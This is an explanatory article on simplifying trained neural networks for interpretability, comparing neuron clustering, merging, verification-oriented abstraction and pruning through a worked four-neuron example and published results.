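# Clustering, pruning, spectral truncation and information-theoretic compression as ways to simplify a neural network for interpretation

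## What it means to simplify a trained network

Simplifying a trained neural network for interpretation means replacing its many internal quantities with a smaller set that a person can study and that still accounts for some chosen part of the network's behaviour. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by examining its insides. Engineers often use the same techniques to reduce the computation a network needs, but a network that runs faster may be no easier to understand.

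A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The last layer produces the network's output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from input to input. A large language model has billions of weights, and listing them all would explain very little about how the model works, even though the list would describe it completely.

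### Coarse-graining and its four choices

Coarse-graining uses a stated rule to replace a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables. For a layer of n neurons with activations h = (h1, …, hn), a coarse-graining is a map C that turns every such list into a shorter list z = C(h) with m < n entries. The map might average groups of neurons, drop some neurons, or keep a few weighted sums. The rule may also involve chance. *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (2026) defines the physical version as a Markov kernel, which assigns to each detailed configuration a probability distribution over coarse ones.

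A shorter list is of little use until somebody checks it against the original. To check it, the analyst needs a second map, which either predicts the output directly from z or rebuilds a full-length list of activations from z to put back into the network. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) applies coarse-graining, a method from physics, to recordings from the mouse hippocampus. It describes a similar step, in which theorists imagine expanding the reduced system back to its original size so that they can directly compare the distributions before and after.

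They also point out that reducing the number of variables does not guarantee simplicity. Describing a fluid by its density and pressure takes far fewer variables than tracking the positions of its molecules, but the equations for those variables have to be simpler too. Similarly, dividing a network's neurons into five clusters gives a short description, but it explains the network poorly if the interactions between clusters need a page of exceptions.

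The position paper *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs and outputs that a coarse-graining scheme for a network should have. The inputs are a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables with an error budget. The outputs are a smaller set of features, an ordering of them by relevance, and a bound on the effect of the neglected features. This list implies four choices that an analyst makes, knowingly or not.

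Simplifying a network requires choosing which units to merge, delete or keep. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but Greenspan and colleagues use the broader term "feature" for any quantity derived from inputs, weights, activations or gradients that an analyst can track as the description gets coarser. A feature can be a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) or a pattern over pairs of inputs.

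The scale parameter sets how coarse the description is. It is the number of clusters in clustering, the number of neurons kept in pruning, and the number of modes kept in spectral truncation. Changing it gives a family of descriptions of the same network.

A relevance criterion gives each unit a score that determines whether it survives at a given setting. The score could be the unit's variance or the damage to the output when the unit is removed. These two scores can rank units very differently, since a unit can vary a lot without anything downstream depending on it. Greenspan and colleagues insist that a feature's relevance always depends on the scale and the behaviour being considered.

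Finally, the analyst chooses the observable, which is the quantity that the reduced description must preserve, and how much error to tolerate. The observable could be accuracy at predicting the next word, the reading of a probe for some unsafe behaviour, or a structural property of the activations. If y is the original output and ŷ is the output of the simplified network, a typical requirement is that the mean of (y − ŷ)² over inputs stays below some number ε. A stricter requirement limits |y − ŷ| on every input. If a network behaves oddly once in ten thousand inputs, a simplified version can meet the average requirement while getting the odd case completely wrong. A report that the error was small is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which error was measured.

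### Blocks and waves

The framing comes from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for relating descriptions of one system at different scales. The standard example is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. Near the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetisation, fluctuations of every size matter at once, from single atoms upwards. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) describes the strategy for such problems as going one length scale at a time.

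One way to carry it out works in ordinary space. Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966 that near the critical point a block of, say, 2×2×2 atoms acts like a single effective magnetic moment, and that blocks influence their neighbours by the same kind of law as atoms do, but with a different effective temperature and magnetic field. The method replaces each spin with a function f of the sum of the spins in its neighbourhood. If f is a step function, the block takes the sign of the majority, and the new variables are again +1 or −1.

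The other way uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the pattern of spins as a sum of waves. The physicist then averages over the waves with wavelengths shorter than some cutoff and keeps the rest. Wilson mainly used this method, removing fluctuations at the atomic scale and then at successively larger ones.

Both operations closely resemble methods from ordinary data analysis, as Meshulam and colleagues explain. Merging spins into blocks is clustering. On a grid, the best clusters are easy to find because the variables most similar to a spin are its neighbours. Discarding short waves is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and drops the others. In a system that looks the same everywhere, the directions it finds are exactly the Fourier waves, and in many such systems the short waves have the least variance.

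A chain of spins shows what a successful coarse-graining looks like. In a long chain where each spin interacts only with its two neighbours, with strength K relative to temperature, the correlation is tanh K between neighbours and (tanh K)² between spins two steps apart. Summing over every second spin leaves a chain of the same type with half the spins and a new strength K′, where tanh K′ = (tanh K)². This preserves every correlation among the remaining spins exactly. For K = 1, the original chain has a correlation of 0.76 between neighbours and 0.58 at two steps. Spins that were two steps apart become neighbours in the thinned chain, where K′ ≈ 0.66 and their correlation, tanh 0.66, is still 0.58.

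This does not hold beyond one dimension. Greenspan and colleagues note that on a two-dimensional grid, the same thinning gives an exact description in which distant spins now interact directly. Removing those long-range interactions by hand makes the model simple again, but it no longer preserves the observables exactly. Deleting neurons from a network should involve the same tradeoff, because it must either complicate the relations among the remaining parts or introduce error.

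*Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013), a review that Kadanoff co-wrote, describes renormalization in general as a map on interaction strengths, K′ = R(K), where K now stands for the whole list of them. Applying the map repeatedly traces a path through the space of possible models. Physicists call a departure from a fixed point of the map relevant if it grows under repetition and irrelevant if it shrinks. So in physics the calculation determines what is important. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to miss that in most tools for simplifying a network, the analyst chooses the relevance criterion at the start and the calculation only applies it.

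Meshulam and colleagues similarly argue that renormalisation is much more than clustering or principal component analysis, because it does not aim to find the best reduction. The boundary between detail and substance is arbitrary, and the physicist studies what happens to the remaining variables as it moves. The practical advice for an interpreter is to examine a network across a range of cluster numbers or cutoffs, and to be suspicious of a finding that appears at only one of them.

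Networks also lack the natural neighbourhoods found in magnets, where atoms sit at definite places. The neurons in a fully connected layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the function the network computes. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) argues that neighbours are typically the most correlated variables in a system with local interactions, so where no neighbourhood exists, one can group the most correlated variables instead. Correlation is a sensible substitute for distance but a weaker one, because it depends on which inputs the analyst feeds in, and two neurons with similar activations may have quite different effects on the output. *Renormalization Redux*, a blog post on field theory and interpretability, leaves open what "local" means for a network and what the natural cutoff is, which in a crystal is the lattice spacing.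 It also counts at least three competing scales in a network: its width, its depth and a characteristic scale of the data.

### Structure in the network and tools from outside

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two things that can be coarse-grained. In implicit renormalisation, the network itself organises information about its data from coarse to fine, both during training and while processing an input. An implicit scheme is a theory of that process. Their clearest case is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. At high noise only the overall composition of a picture survives, and edges and textures appear as the noise falls, so the noise level serves as the scale. The scale is less clear in language models. Their activations track topic and speaker, which stay stable over long stretches of text, as well as grammar and the meaning of single words,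 but nobody trained the models to sort these by scale.

In explicit renormalisation, an analyst simplifies a trained network using a chosen scale parameter and rule. Greenspan and colleagues list clustering neurons, pruning neurons, truncating a spectral decomposition and information-theoretic compression as heuristic methods, each with its own notion of scale and relevance. Spectral truncation might, for instance, keep only the strongest modes of a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. "There is much less relevant literature for explicit renormalisation", they wrote in February 2026. Clustering and pruning have long histories, but little work has treated them as coarse-graining schemes and examined which structure in the network they preserve.

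They mainly ask that a tool's explicit cutoff respect the network's implicit one. A network is trained with finite resources, so it resolves the structure in its data only down to some effective resolution. An interpretation may be coarser than that but should not be finer, because there is no learned structure below that resolution, and a tool that keeps splitting will produce distinctions that come from the tool rather than the network. They also want separation of scales, meaning a guarantee that discarded detail can change the observable only by a small, bounded amount, and they list several ways a scheme could fail to provide it.

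The idea that a trained network has a definite implicit resolution is a conjecture. The evidence cited for it is that kernel eigenvalues can show a gap between a few strong modes and a long tail of weak ones, and that some directions in activation space have hardly any variance. These regularities are real, but an analyst sees them only after choosing a kernel and a set of inputs, which makes it hard to check an explicit cutoff against the implicit one independently. There may also be no gap. Meshulam and colleagues looked for one in the activity of more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus and found no clear low-dimensional structure of this kind. A mouse brain is not an artificial network, so the result does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that a large network can work without having an obvious place to cut. In such a case, the scale parameter is a convention that the analyst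 has to defend.

Greenspan and colleagues say that a setting such as a network's width or a tool's dictionary size is not a scale in their sense, and that any scale natural to a network is probably a combination of several quantities. The number of clusters is also a setting of the tool. It may follow some coarse-to-fine order in the network, but someone has to show that it does. Greenspan and colleagues expect a rich analogy with physics rather than a strict correspondence, and they do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the physicist's sense.

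### Superposition and the choice of unit

Neurons are convenient units because they are easy to list and the network's weights attach to them. But a neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied small networks whose inputs contained known features and found that the networks packed several features into overlapping directions when each feature appeared only rarely.

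A case with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Let the features correspond to three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- feature A gives activations (1, 0)
- feature B gives (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C gives (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for A is the first activation, or zero if that activation is negative. The reading is 1 when A alone is present and 0 when B or C alone is present, so the packing causes no error as long as the features appear one at a time. When A and B appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for A falls to 0.5. This interference adds little error overall when features are rare.

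An interpreter who removes the second neuron can still see A but can no longer tell B from C. Removing the first neuron erases A but leaves B and C distinguishable. Neither neuron represents a single feature, and clustering two neurons cannot yield three features. A relevance score for each neuron would blend the importance of several features.

The alternative is to take directions as the units, but even a plane has infinitely many, so a method has to choose among them. According to Meshulam and colleagues, principal component analysis treats rotations of the space as meaningful, while clustering treats the separate identity of each variable as meaningful. Superposition is a problem for both. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so a layer with n neurons has at most n of them, which is too few if the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders,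 another explicit method, address this problem by learning a larger dictionary of directions and rebuilding each list of activations from only a few of them. A wider dictionary often splits a coarse "scientist" feature into features for individual scientists.

Superposition is a hypothesis about how trained networks store information, and it is well supported in toy networks built to exhibit it. Greenspan and colleagues regard its underlying assumption, that features are straight-line directions, as a useful approximation that probably misses contextual, hierarchical and non-linear structure. An analyst who chooses a unit is therefore making an assumption about how the network is organised, which may be wrong, before computing any relevance score.

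### The four-neuron example

A network small enough to check by hand makes these choices concrete. It has three inputs, all independent of one another. Two of them, a and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The third is a trigger r, which is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Four hidden neurons feed a single output y:

| Neuron | Activation | Possible values | Mean square of activation | Weight to output | Contribution to y |
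|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3a | −3 or +3 | 9 | 1/6 | a/2 |
| h2 | 3a | −3 or +3 | 9 | 1/6 | a/2 |
| h3 | b | −1 or +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | r | 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 10r |

Adding the last column gives

y = h1/6 + h2/6 + 0·h3 + 10·h4 = a + 10r.

On 99 of every 100 inputs, the output is a, which is either −1 or +1. On the remaining one, it is 9 or 11. The mean square of the output is E[a²] + 20·E[a·r] + 100·E[r²]. The middle term is zero because a and r are independent and a averages to zero, which leaves 1 + 0 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. Half of that comes from a, which is nonzero on every input, and half from r, which is nonzero on only 1% of them.

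In the network, neurons h1 and h2 have the same activation on every input and the same weight to the output, so both represent the same variable.

The network also represents a variable that it does not use. The value of b can be recovered without error from the activation of h3, but the output never depends on it. Whether h3 belongs in a simplified description depends entirely on the observable. Someone who wants to predict y can leave h3 out, but someone who wants to know what information about the inputs is present in the hidden layer needs it, because it is one of only three things there.

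The network also has a rare variable with a large effect. Of the four neurons, h4 has the smallest mean square activation, 900 times smaller than that of h1, but when it is active it moves the output ten times as far from zero as the variable a can. This is a toy version of a behaviour that occurs only on unusual inputs. An analyst who draws 100 inputs at random has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power 100) of never seeing it.

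The example is easier to interpret than a real network. Its neurons are linear, its inputs are independent, and each neuron carries exactly one variable, so there is no superposition and the neurons are the right units of analysis.

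## Clustering neurons: grouping by similarity

Clustering divides neurons into groups and treats each group as a single unit. The groups can range from one per neuron, which changes nothing, to one for a whole layer, which reduces the layer to a single number. Between these extremes, the result depends on how the analyst defines "similar", since two neurons can be alike in one sense and quite different in another.

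### Three kinds of similarity

Two neurons may be similar because they are active on the same inputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measure this by the absolute covariance of their activations over a dataset:

S_ij = |average of (h_i − mean of h_i) × (h_j − mean of h_j)|

Dividing the absolute covariance of two neurons by the product of their standard deviations gives their absolute correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Because of the absolute value, two neurons also count as similar if one is reliably low whenever the other is high.

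Neurons can also be grouped by the strength of the weights between them. Neurons in the same layer have no such weights, so they end up in the same group when they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before or after.

A third measure compares neurons by their effects on the output. For each neuron i, Lange and colleagues compute how much each output changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. This gives a list of derivatives g_i, one per output. The similarity of neurons i and j is the absolute value of the average of g_i · g_j over inputs.

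These measures can produce very different groups, as the four-neuron example shows. The covariance of h1 and h2 is 9, and the covariance of every other pair is zero, so the groups by activation are {h1, h2}, {h3} and {h4}. The derivatives of y with respect to the four neurons are 1/6, 1/6, 0 and 10. After normalisation, the similarity by effect is 1 between any two of h1, h2 and h4, and 0 between h3 and any other neuron. Grouping by effect therefore puts h4, the rare trigger, with the two neurons that carry a. The example is extreme because it has only one output, so all neurons that affect the output change it along the same line. In a network with ten outputs, the neurons' effects can differ in more ways.

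Lange and colleagues tested whether real networks show the same disagreement. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and dropped 21 that scored below 80 per cent. They compared eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream", based on how neurons respond to inputs, and four were "downstream", based on how neurons affect the outputs or the training loss. For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, which is the total similarity within groups minus the amount expected by chance. The search also determined the number of groups, which was rarely more than six.

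Upstream measures usually agreed with one another, as did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families, although the researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent groups. Much of the agreement among downstream measures also appeared in 500 untrained networks, so it is weak evidence that training organised the neurons in that way. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only after training.

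Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, sharpened the groups more than any other method did. This contradicted another of Lange and colleagues' predictions, that dropout would spread functions over many neurons and so blur the groups. They attribute the result to dropout turning the members of each group into near-copies, so that when one is missing another can supply similar information. Near-copies are ideal for merging, but a network full of them doesn't necessarily split its task into parts. Lange and colleagues say the effect has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

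### Splitting the graph of weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough work on grouping neurons by weights. It represents the network as a graph where every neuron is a node, including inputs and outputs. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter. The graph includes no data or activations.

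They then need a score for any proposed division into groups X1, …, Xk. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its members' degrees. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of edges leaving the group) / (volume of the group).

A low n-cut means that connections are strong within groups and weak between them. Dividing n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives a more intuitive number. If we pick a group at random, and then pick an edge end in it with probability proportional to the edge's strength, n-cut/k is the chance that the edge leads out of the group.

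In the four-neuron example, the weights from the inputs are 3, 3, 1 and 1. We can divide the network into the groups {a, h1, h2}, {r, h4, y} and {b, h3}. The only edges between groups run from h1 and h2 to the output, with a total strength of 1/3. The first group has volume 12.33, the second has volume 22.33, and no edges leave the third. The n-cut is therefore 0.33/12.33 + 0.33/22.33 + 0 ≈ 0.04, so the division into three is nearly perfect.

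Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Form the matrix L = D − A, where A holds the edge strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal, and divide each row by the neuron's degree.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
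3. Use those k numbers as the neuron's coordinates in space.
4. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k compact groups, on the coordinates.

A low n-cut alone proves little, because any network with a few large weights and many small ones is easy to divide into clusters with a low n-cut. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies, its low n-cut must depend on the arrangement of its weights as well as their sizes.

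Most of their experiments used 12 groups. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some runs included weight pruning, which here means further training in which 90 per cent of individual weights end up at zero. These are some of the results, averaged over five networks each:

| Network and task | Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
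|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | dropout, weight pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | penalty on absolute weights (L1), weight pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | dropout, weight pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs (CIFAR-10) | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
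| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs (CIFAR-10) | dropout, weight pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Trained networks are often more clusterable than chance, but this depends heavily on architecture and training. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 for its shuffled versions.

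The groups are still poorly separated in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70 per cent of the edge strength at a typical group leads outside it, and for the plainly trained network the figure is 84 per cent. Someone who studies one group in isolation therefore ignores most of its connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which applied the same method with 320 shuffles, also called its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that study, five of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles.

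To test whether the structure comes from learning, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. After pruning, none of the 20 networks was more clusterable than its shuffles. When they cut the set to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany learning or memorisation, rather than result from running the training algorithm alone. The function of the groups is harder to establish. Networks that added two digits shown side by side were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks shown two digits of the same class, which fits the idea that separate groups handle separate sub-tasks. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines had n-cuts between those of networks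 trained on each dataset alone. If each kind of picture had its own region of the network, the n-cuts should have been lower than both.

The method also has the weakness that one disconnected neuron can produce a perfect score. In the small example, the best cut into two groups separates {b, h3} from everything else and has an n-cut of exactly zero, because the outgoing weight of h3 is zero. Filan and colleagues occasionally found the same problem in networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, where small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which was reasonable for their purpose but means that their averages exclude such cases.

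The results also depend on the number of groups. For pruned fully connected networks, they held with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, which makes them fairly robust over that range. With two groups, however, none of the 40 networks was significantly clusterable. This suggests that these networks have some finer structure but no single main division.

### Testing whether groups have a function

A group with dense internal connections may not do anything recognisable. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested groups for two properties expected of a specialised group. A group is important if removing it damages the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input. They formed the groups by spectral clustering, using either weights or correlations between activations, and split any group that spanned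 several layers. They then compared each group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

To measure a group's importance, they removed it and recorded the drop in accuracy. They summarised the results in two ways. The first, the Fisher statistic, rises when more groups than expected rank near the top of their random comparisons, and would be about 0.98 if the groups were no different from random. The second compares the average group with the average random set, and equals 1 if there is no difference.

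The two summaries often lead to different conclusions. For VGG-16, an ImageNet network, clustering by weights across the whole network gave a Fisher statistic of 2.54 and an average of 1.21, so the groups were more important than random ones by both measures. For the CIFAR-10 network, the same kind of clustering gave a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an average of only 0.68. Some groups were exceptionally important, while the typical group was less important than a random one. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern more mildly, with averages between 0.93 and 0.98. An analyst who explains the groups in such a partition one by one will spend much of the time on groups that hardly matter.

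To test coherence, Hod and colleagues constructed an image to excite a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible, then measured the group's response. On the CIFAR-10 network, groups based on correlated activations did much better than random ones, with averages of 1.33 and 1.38. This advantage comes partly from the grouping method itself, because neurons that tend to be active on the same images should be easier to excite with a single image. Groups based on weights don't have that built-in advantage, and their averages across all networks were between 0.87 and 1.10.

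They also checked whether groups specialise in particular classes, such as dogs or trucks, by comparing the drop in accuracy across classes. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the average group was less class-specific than a random set. Filan (2024) sums up the work in his thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, by saying that some of the groups clustering finds are important and coherent, but not all. Hod and colleagues recommend the tests for finding groups worth studying. The tests don't identify what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

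*Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards describing individual groups. Its method, *InnerSightNet*, groups neurons that have similar patterns of strong positive and negative weights to the layers on either side, whether or not the neurons connect to each other. The algorithm estimates each neuron's probability of belonging to each group from the current description of the groups, updates the description from these probabilities, and repeats. It tries every number of groups up to 20 and keeps the one that scores best on a mix of similarity and structure.

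On a digit-classification network with layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, the method found 14, 15 and 10 groups, respectively. Switching off one group in the first layer cut accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.57 per cent, and accuracy on 1 and 2 by between 5 and 6 per cent. Lan and colleagues suggest that this group extracts shared geometric features such as curves and angles. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of the measured drops, and other interpretations would fit them equally well.

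They also trained a network to tell cats from dogs, which it did with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Switching off any one group in its third convolutional layer left accuracy at 96.9 per cent or more, but switching off the three groups they had marked as key reduced it to 55.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing groups only one at a time would have badly understated their combined effect.

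Lan and colleagues also report that switching off a "noise" group in that layer raised accuracy from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent, which is one more correct image in a test set of 1,000. Keeping only the key groups reduced the convolutional layers from 224 neurons to 70 and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. In the same comparison, the clustering of Filan and colleagues kept more neurons (105) but lost less accuracy (4.5 points), so neither method is clearly better.

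All of these experiments used image classifiers, most of them small. *InnerSightNet* takes about four hours on a fully connected network whose largest layer has 128 neurons, so it seems impractical for language models in its present form. Filan and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their results hold outside image classification.

### Merging a group into one neuron

After choosing the groups, an analyst who wants fewer variables has to replace each group with one number. The analyst usually uses the group's average activation, or the activation of one representative member, and adds up the members' outgoing weights.

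It is easy to work out exactly what this costs. Suppose a group of m neurons sends w1h1 + … + wmhm to some neuron in the next layer. After the merge, that neuron receives (w1 + … + wm) × h̄, where h̄ is the average activation. If w̄ is the average weight, the difference between the two is

sum over i of (w_i − w̄)(h_i − h̄).

This is zero if all members have the same activation or all have the same outgoing weight, so exact similarity either upstream or downstream is enough. It can be nonzero only when members differ in both activation and outgoing weight.

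Clustering the example's four neurons into three groups, {h1, h2}, {h3} and {h4}, does not change the output. The merged neuron has activation 3a and outgoing weight 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, so it contributes a to the output, as h1 and h2 did together.

With two groups, the outcome depends on the similarity measure. Ordinary Euclidean distance between activations is a common choice. The mean squared distance between h3 and h4 is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, whereas h4 is 9.01 from h1 and h3 is 10 from h1. So h3 and h4 merge, for no better reason than that both have small activations. Their average is (b + r)/2 and their summed weight is 0 + 10 = 10, which gives

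ŷ = a + 5b + 5r.

The simplified network now depends strongly on b, which has no effect on the original network's output. The error is 5r − 5b, and its mean square is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, more than ten times the mean square of the original output.

Refitting the outgoing weights to match the original output brings the error down to 0.99, only slightly better than the 1.00 from deleting both neurons. The refitted network computes roughly ŷ = a + 0.1b + 0.1r. The refit has shrunk the weight on the merged neuron almost to zero, which nearly removes the trigger's effect on the output. The refitted network is therefore nearly right on the 99 per cent of inputs without the trigger, but wrong by about 10 on the rest.

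The table compares this with two other ways to form the groups:

| Groups | Output with summed weights | Mean squared error | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2}, {h3}, {h4} | a + 10r | 0 | 0 |
| {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | a + 5b + 5r | 25.25 | 0.99 |
| {h1, h2, h4}, {h3} | 20.7a + 3.4r | 387 | 0.97 |
| {h1, h2, h3}, {h4} | 0.67a + 0.11b + 10r | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row groups neurons with similar derivatives, and gives by far the worst result with summed weights. The last row shows that two groups can work quite well if the neuron that nothing depends on is grouped with the duplicates and the trigger is left on its own. Clustering by activation distance doesn't find this division because it ignores downstream effects. Greenspan and colleagues warn more generally that the coarse description may be cryptic if the analyst's idea of closeness is badly out of line with how the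 network couples its parts.

### Merging with guarantees

The errors above are averages, but researchers in network verification need error bounds that hold without exception, because they try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range. They merge neurons because proofs take a lot of computation and checking a smaller network takes less.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons with similar activations and bounds the resulting error. Its main theorem combines the error that has built up by one layer with the largest distance of any neuron in the next layer from its group's representative. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the activations entering a layer are off by at most e, and the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most s. The weighted sum in each neuron is then off by at most s × e. Common non-linear functions, such as replacing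 negative numbers with zero, cannot enlarge a difference. Merging neurons in this layer adds at most a further ε. So the error after the layer is at most

s × e + ε.

Repeating this over L layers gives ε × (1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1)). For s = 2, ε = 0.01 and ten layers, the bound is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single merge. The merges in the first layer account for 5.12 of this and those in the last layer for 0.01. This is the intuition for why *DeepAbstract* favors merging near the output, where fewer layers remain to multiply the error.

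Real errors are usually far smaller than such a bound, because it assumes that every neuron has its largest possible error on the same input and in the most harmful direction. For example, if a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.02 and each incoming activation is off by 0.01, the sum is off by 0.02 when all the errors line up, but typically by only about 0.002 when their signs are random. The bound is then ten times the typical error after one layer, and this gap multiplies over many layers. The bound is still valid, but it may be too loose to rule anything out.

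*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) instead guarantees that the merged network's output is never lower than the original's. The outgoing weights are again sums, but each incoming weight is the largest or smallest of the original ones, depending on whether increasing it raises or lowers the output. Suppose two neurons compute 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ from inputs between 0 and 1, and the output adds them, giving 3x₁ + 4x₂. The merged neuron takes the larger weight for each input, so it computes 2x₁ + 3x₂. Its outgoing weight is 2, which makes the new output 4x₁ + 6x₂. This is at most 10, which proves that the original never reaches 12. It doesn't settle whether the original reaches 9, because the merged network can reach 9 even though the original's maximum is 7. In such cases the verifier splits the merged neuron again and retries.

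This is an attractive way to choose the scale for interpretation, because how finely to divide the network depends on the question being asked. However, the merged neuron is hard to interpret because it is an exaggeration that is useful in a proof and its activation need not resemble that of any neuron in the original network.

### Neurons with several roles and neurons that work together

Merging by similarity assumes that each neuron has one role and that neurons with similar activations or weights have similar functions. Both assumptions hold by construction for h1 and h2.

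They fail easily when neurons carry several variables each, as superposition predicts. Let u, v and w be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let three neurons compute

x1 = u + v, x2 = u + w, x3 = v + w.

Suppose three neurons have activations x1 = u + v, x2 = u + w and x3 = v + w, where u, v and w are independent and have equal variance. If their outgoing weights are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, the output is exactly u. Every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.5, so clustering by correlation can't distinguish between the possible merges. But merging x1 with x2 leaves the output unchanged, because their outgoing weights are equal, while merging x1 with x3 changes the output to (u + w)/2 and loses half its variance, which refitting the weights can't recover. Even merging x1 with x2 doesn't make the network easier to understand, because the merged neuron's activation, u + (v + w)/2,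 mixes all three variables.

The opposite failure involves neurons that differ from each other but work together. One neuron might be active only when x is positive and another only when x is negative, with the output subtracting the second from the first to recover x. They are never active together, so their activations differ greatly, and merging them by averaging and summing destroys the output because their outgoing weights cancel. Explaining either neuron still requires the other. Clustering by weights may well group them, since they share an input and an output, but a cluster in the sense of Filan and colleagues is a candidate module to study as a whole, rather than a set of duplicates to replace with a single number.

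One response is to let neurons belong to several groups at once. In soft membership, neuron i belongs to group j with a share P_ij, and each neuron's shares add up to 1. *InnerSightNet* uses probabilities of this kind. Lange and colleagues used only hard assignments in their experiments but found cases where soft ones scored higher. With soft membership, the analyst does not have to force a neuron with two roles into one group and can see which neurons are ambiguous. But the shares are never negative, which limits what they can separate. In the earlier example of three features packed into two neurons, the reading for feature B is −0.5 × h1 + 0.87 × h2, and non-negative shares cannot produce the minus sign. Allowing negative shares would solve this, but the groups would then be arbitrary directions in activation space, so the method would no longer cluster neurons.

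Another option is to cluster neurons by their effect on the output. The derivative measure of effect did badly on the four-neuron example, but an analyst can instead compare each neuron's contribution to the output on each input, which is its activation times its outgoing weight. The four contributions are a/2, a/2, 0 and 10r. The mean squared distance is now 0.25 between h3 and h1 and 1 between h3 and h4, so h3 joins the duplicates and the trigger stays separate. The last row of the table gives the error for this clustering, which is 0.12, or 0.03 after refitting.

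The improvement depends on the observable and on the sample. If someone wants to know whether b is present in the hidden layer, grouping it with a obscures the answer. A sample of 100 inputs can also easily miss the trigger. The contributions of h3 and h4 are then both zero on every sampled input, so clustering by contribution groups them together.

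## Pruning neurons: keeping what the output depends on

Pruning deletes some of a network's neurons and leaves the rest as they are. Unlike in merging, nothing replaces a deleted neuron's contribution to the output. Merging h1 and h2 in the four-neuron example left the output unchanged, but if an analyst deletes h2 instead, h1 keeps its old weight of 1/6 and the output becomes a/2 + 10r. The advantage of pruning is that each remaining neuron is an original neuron with its original weights, rather than an average of several.

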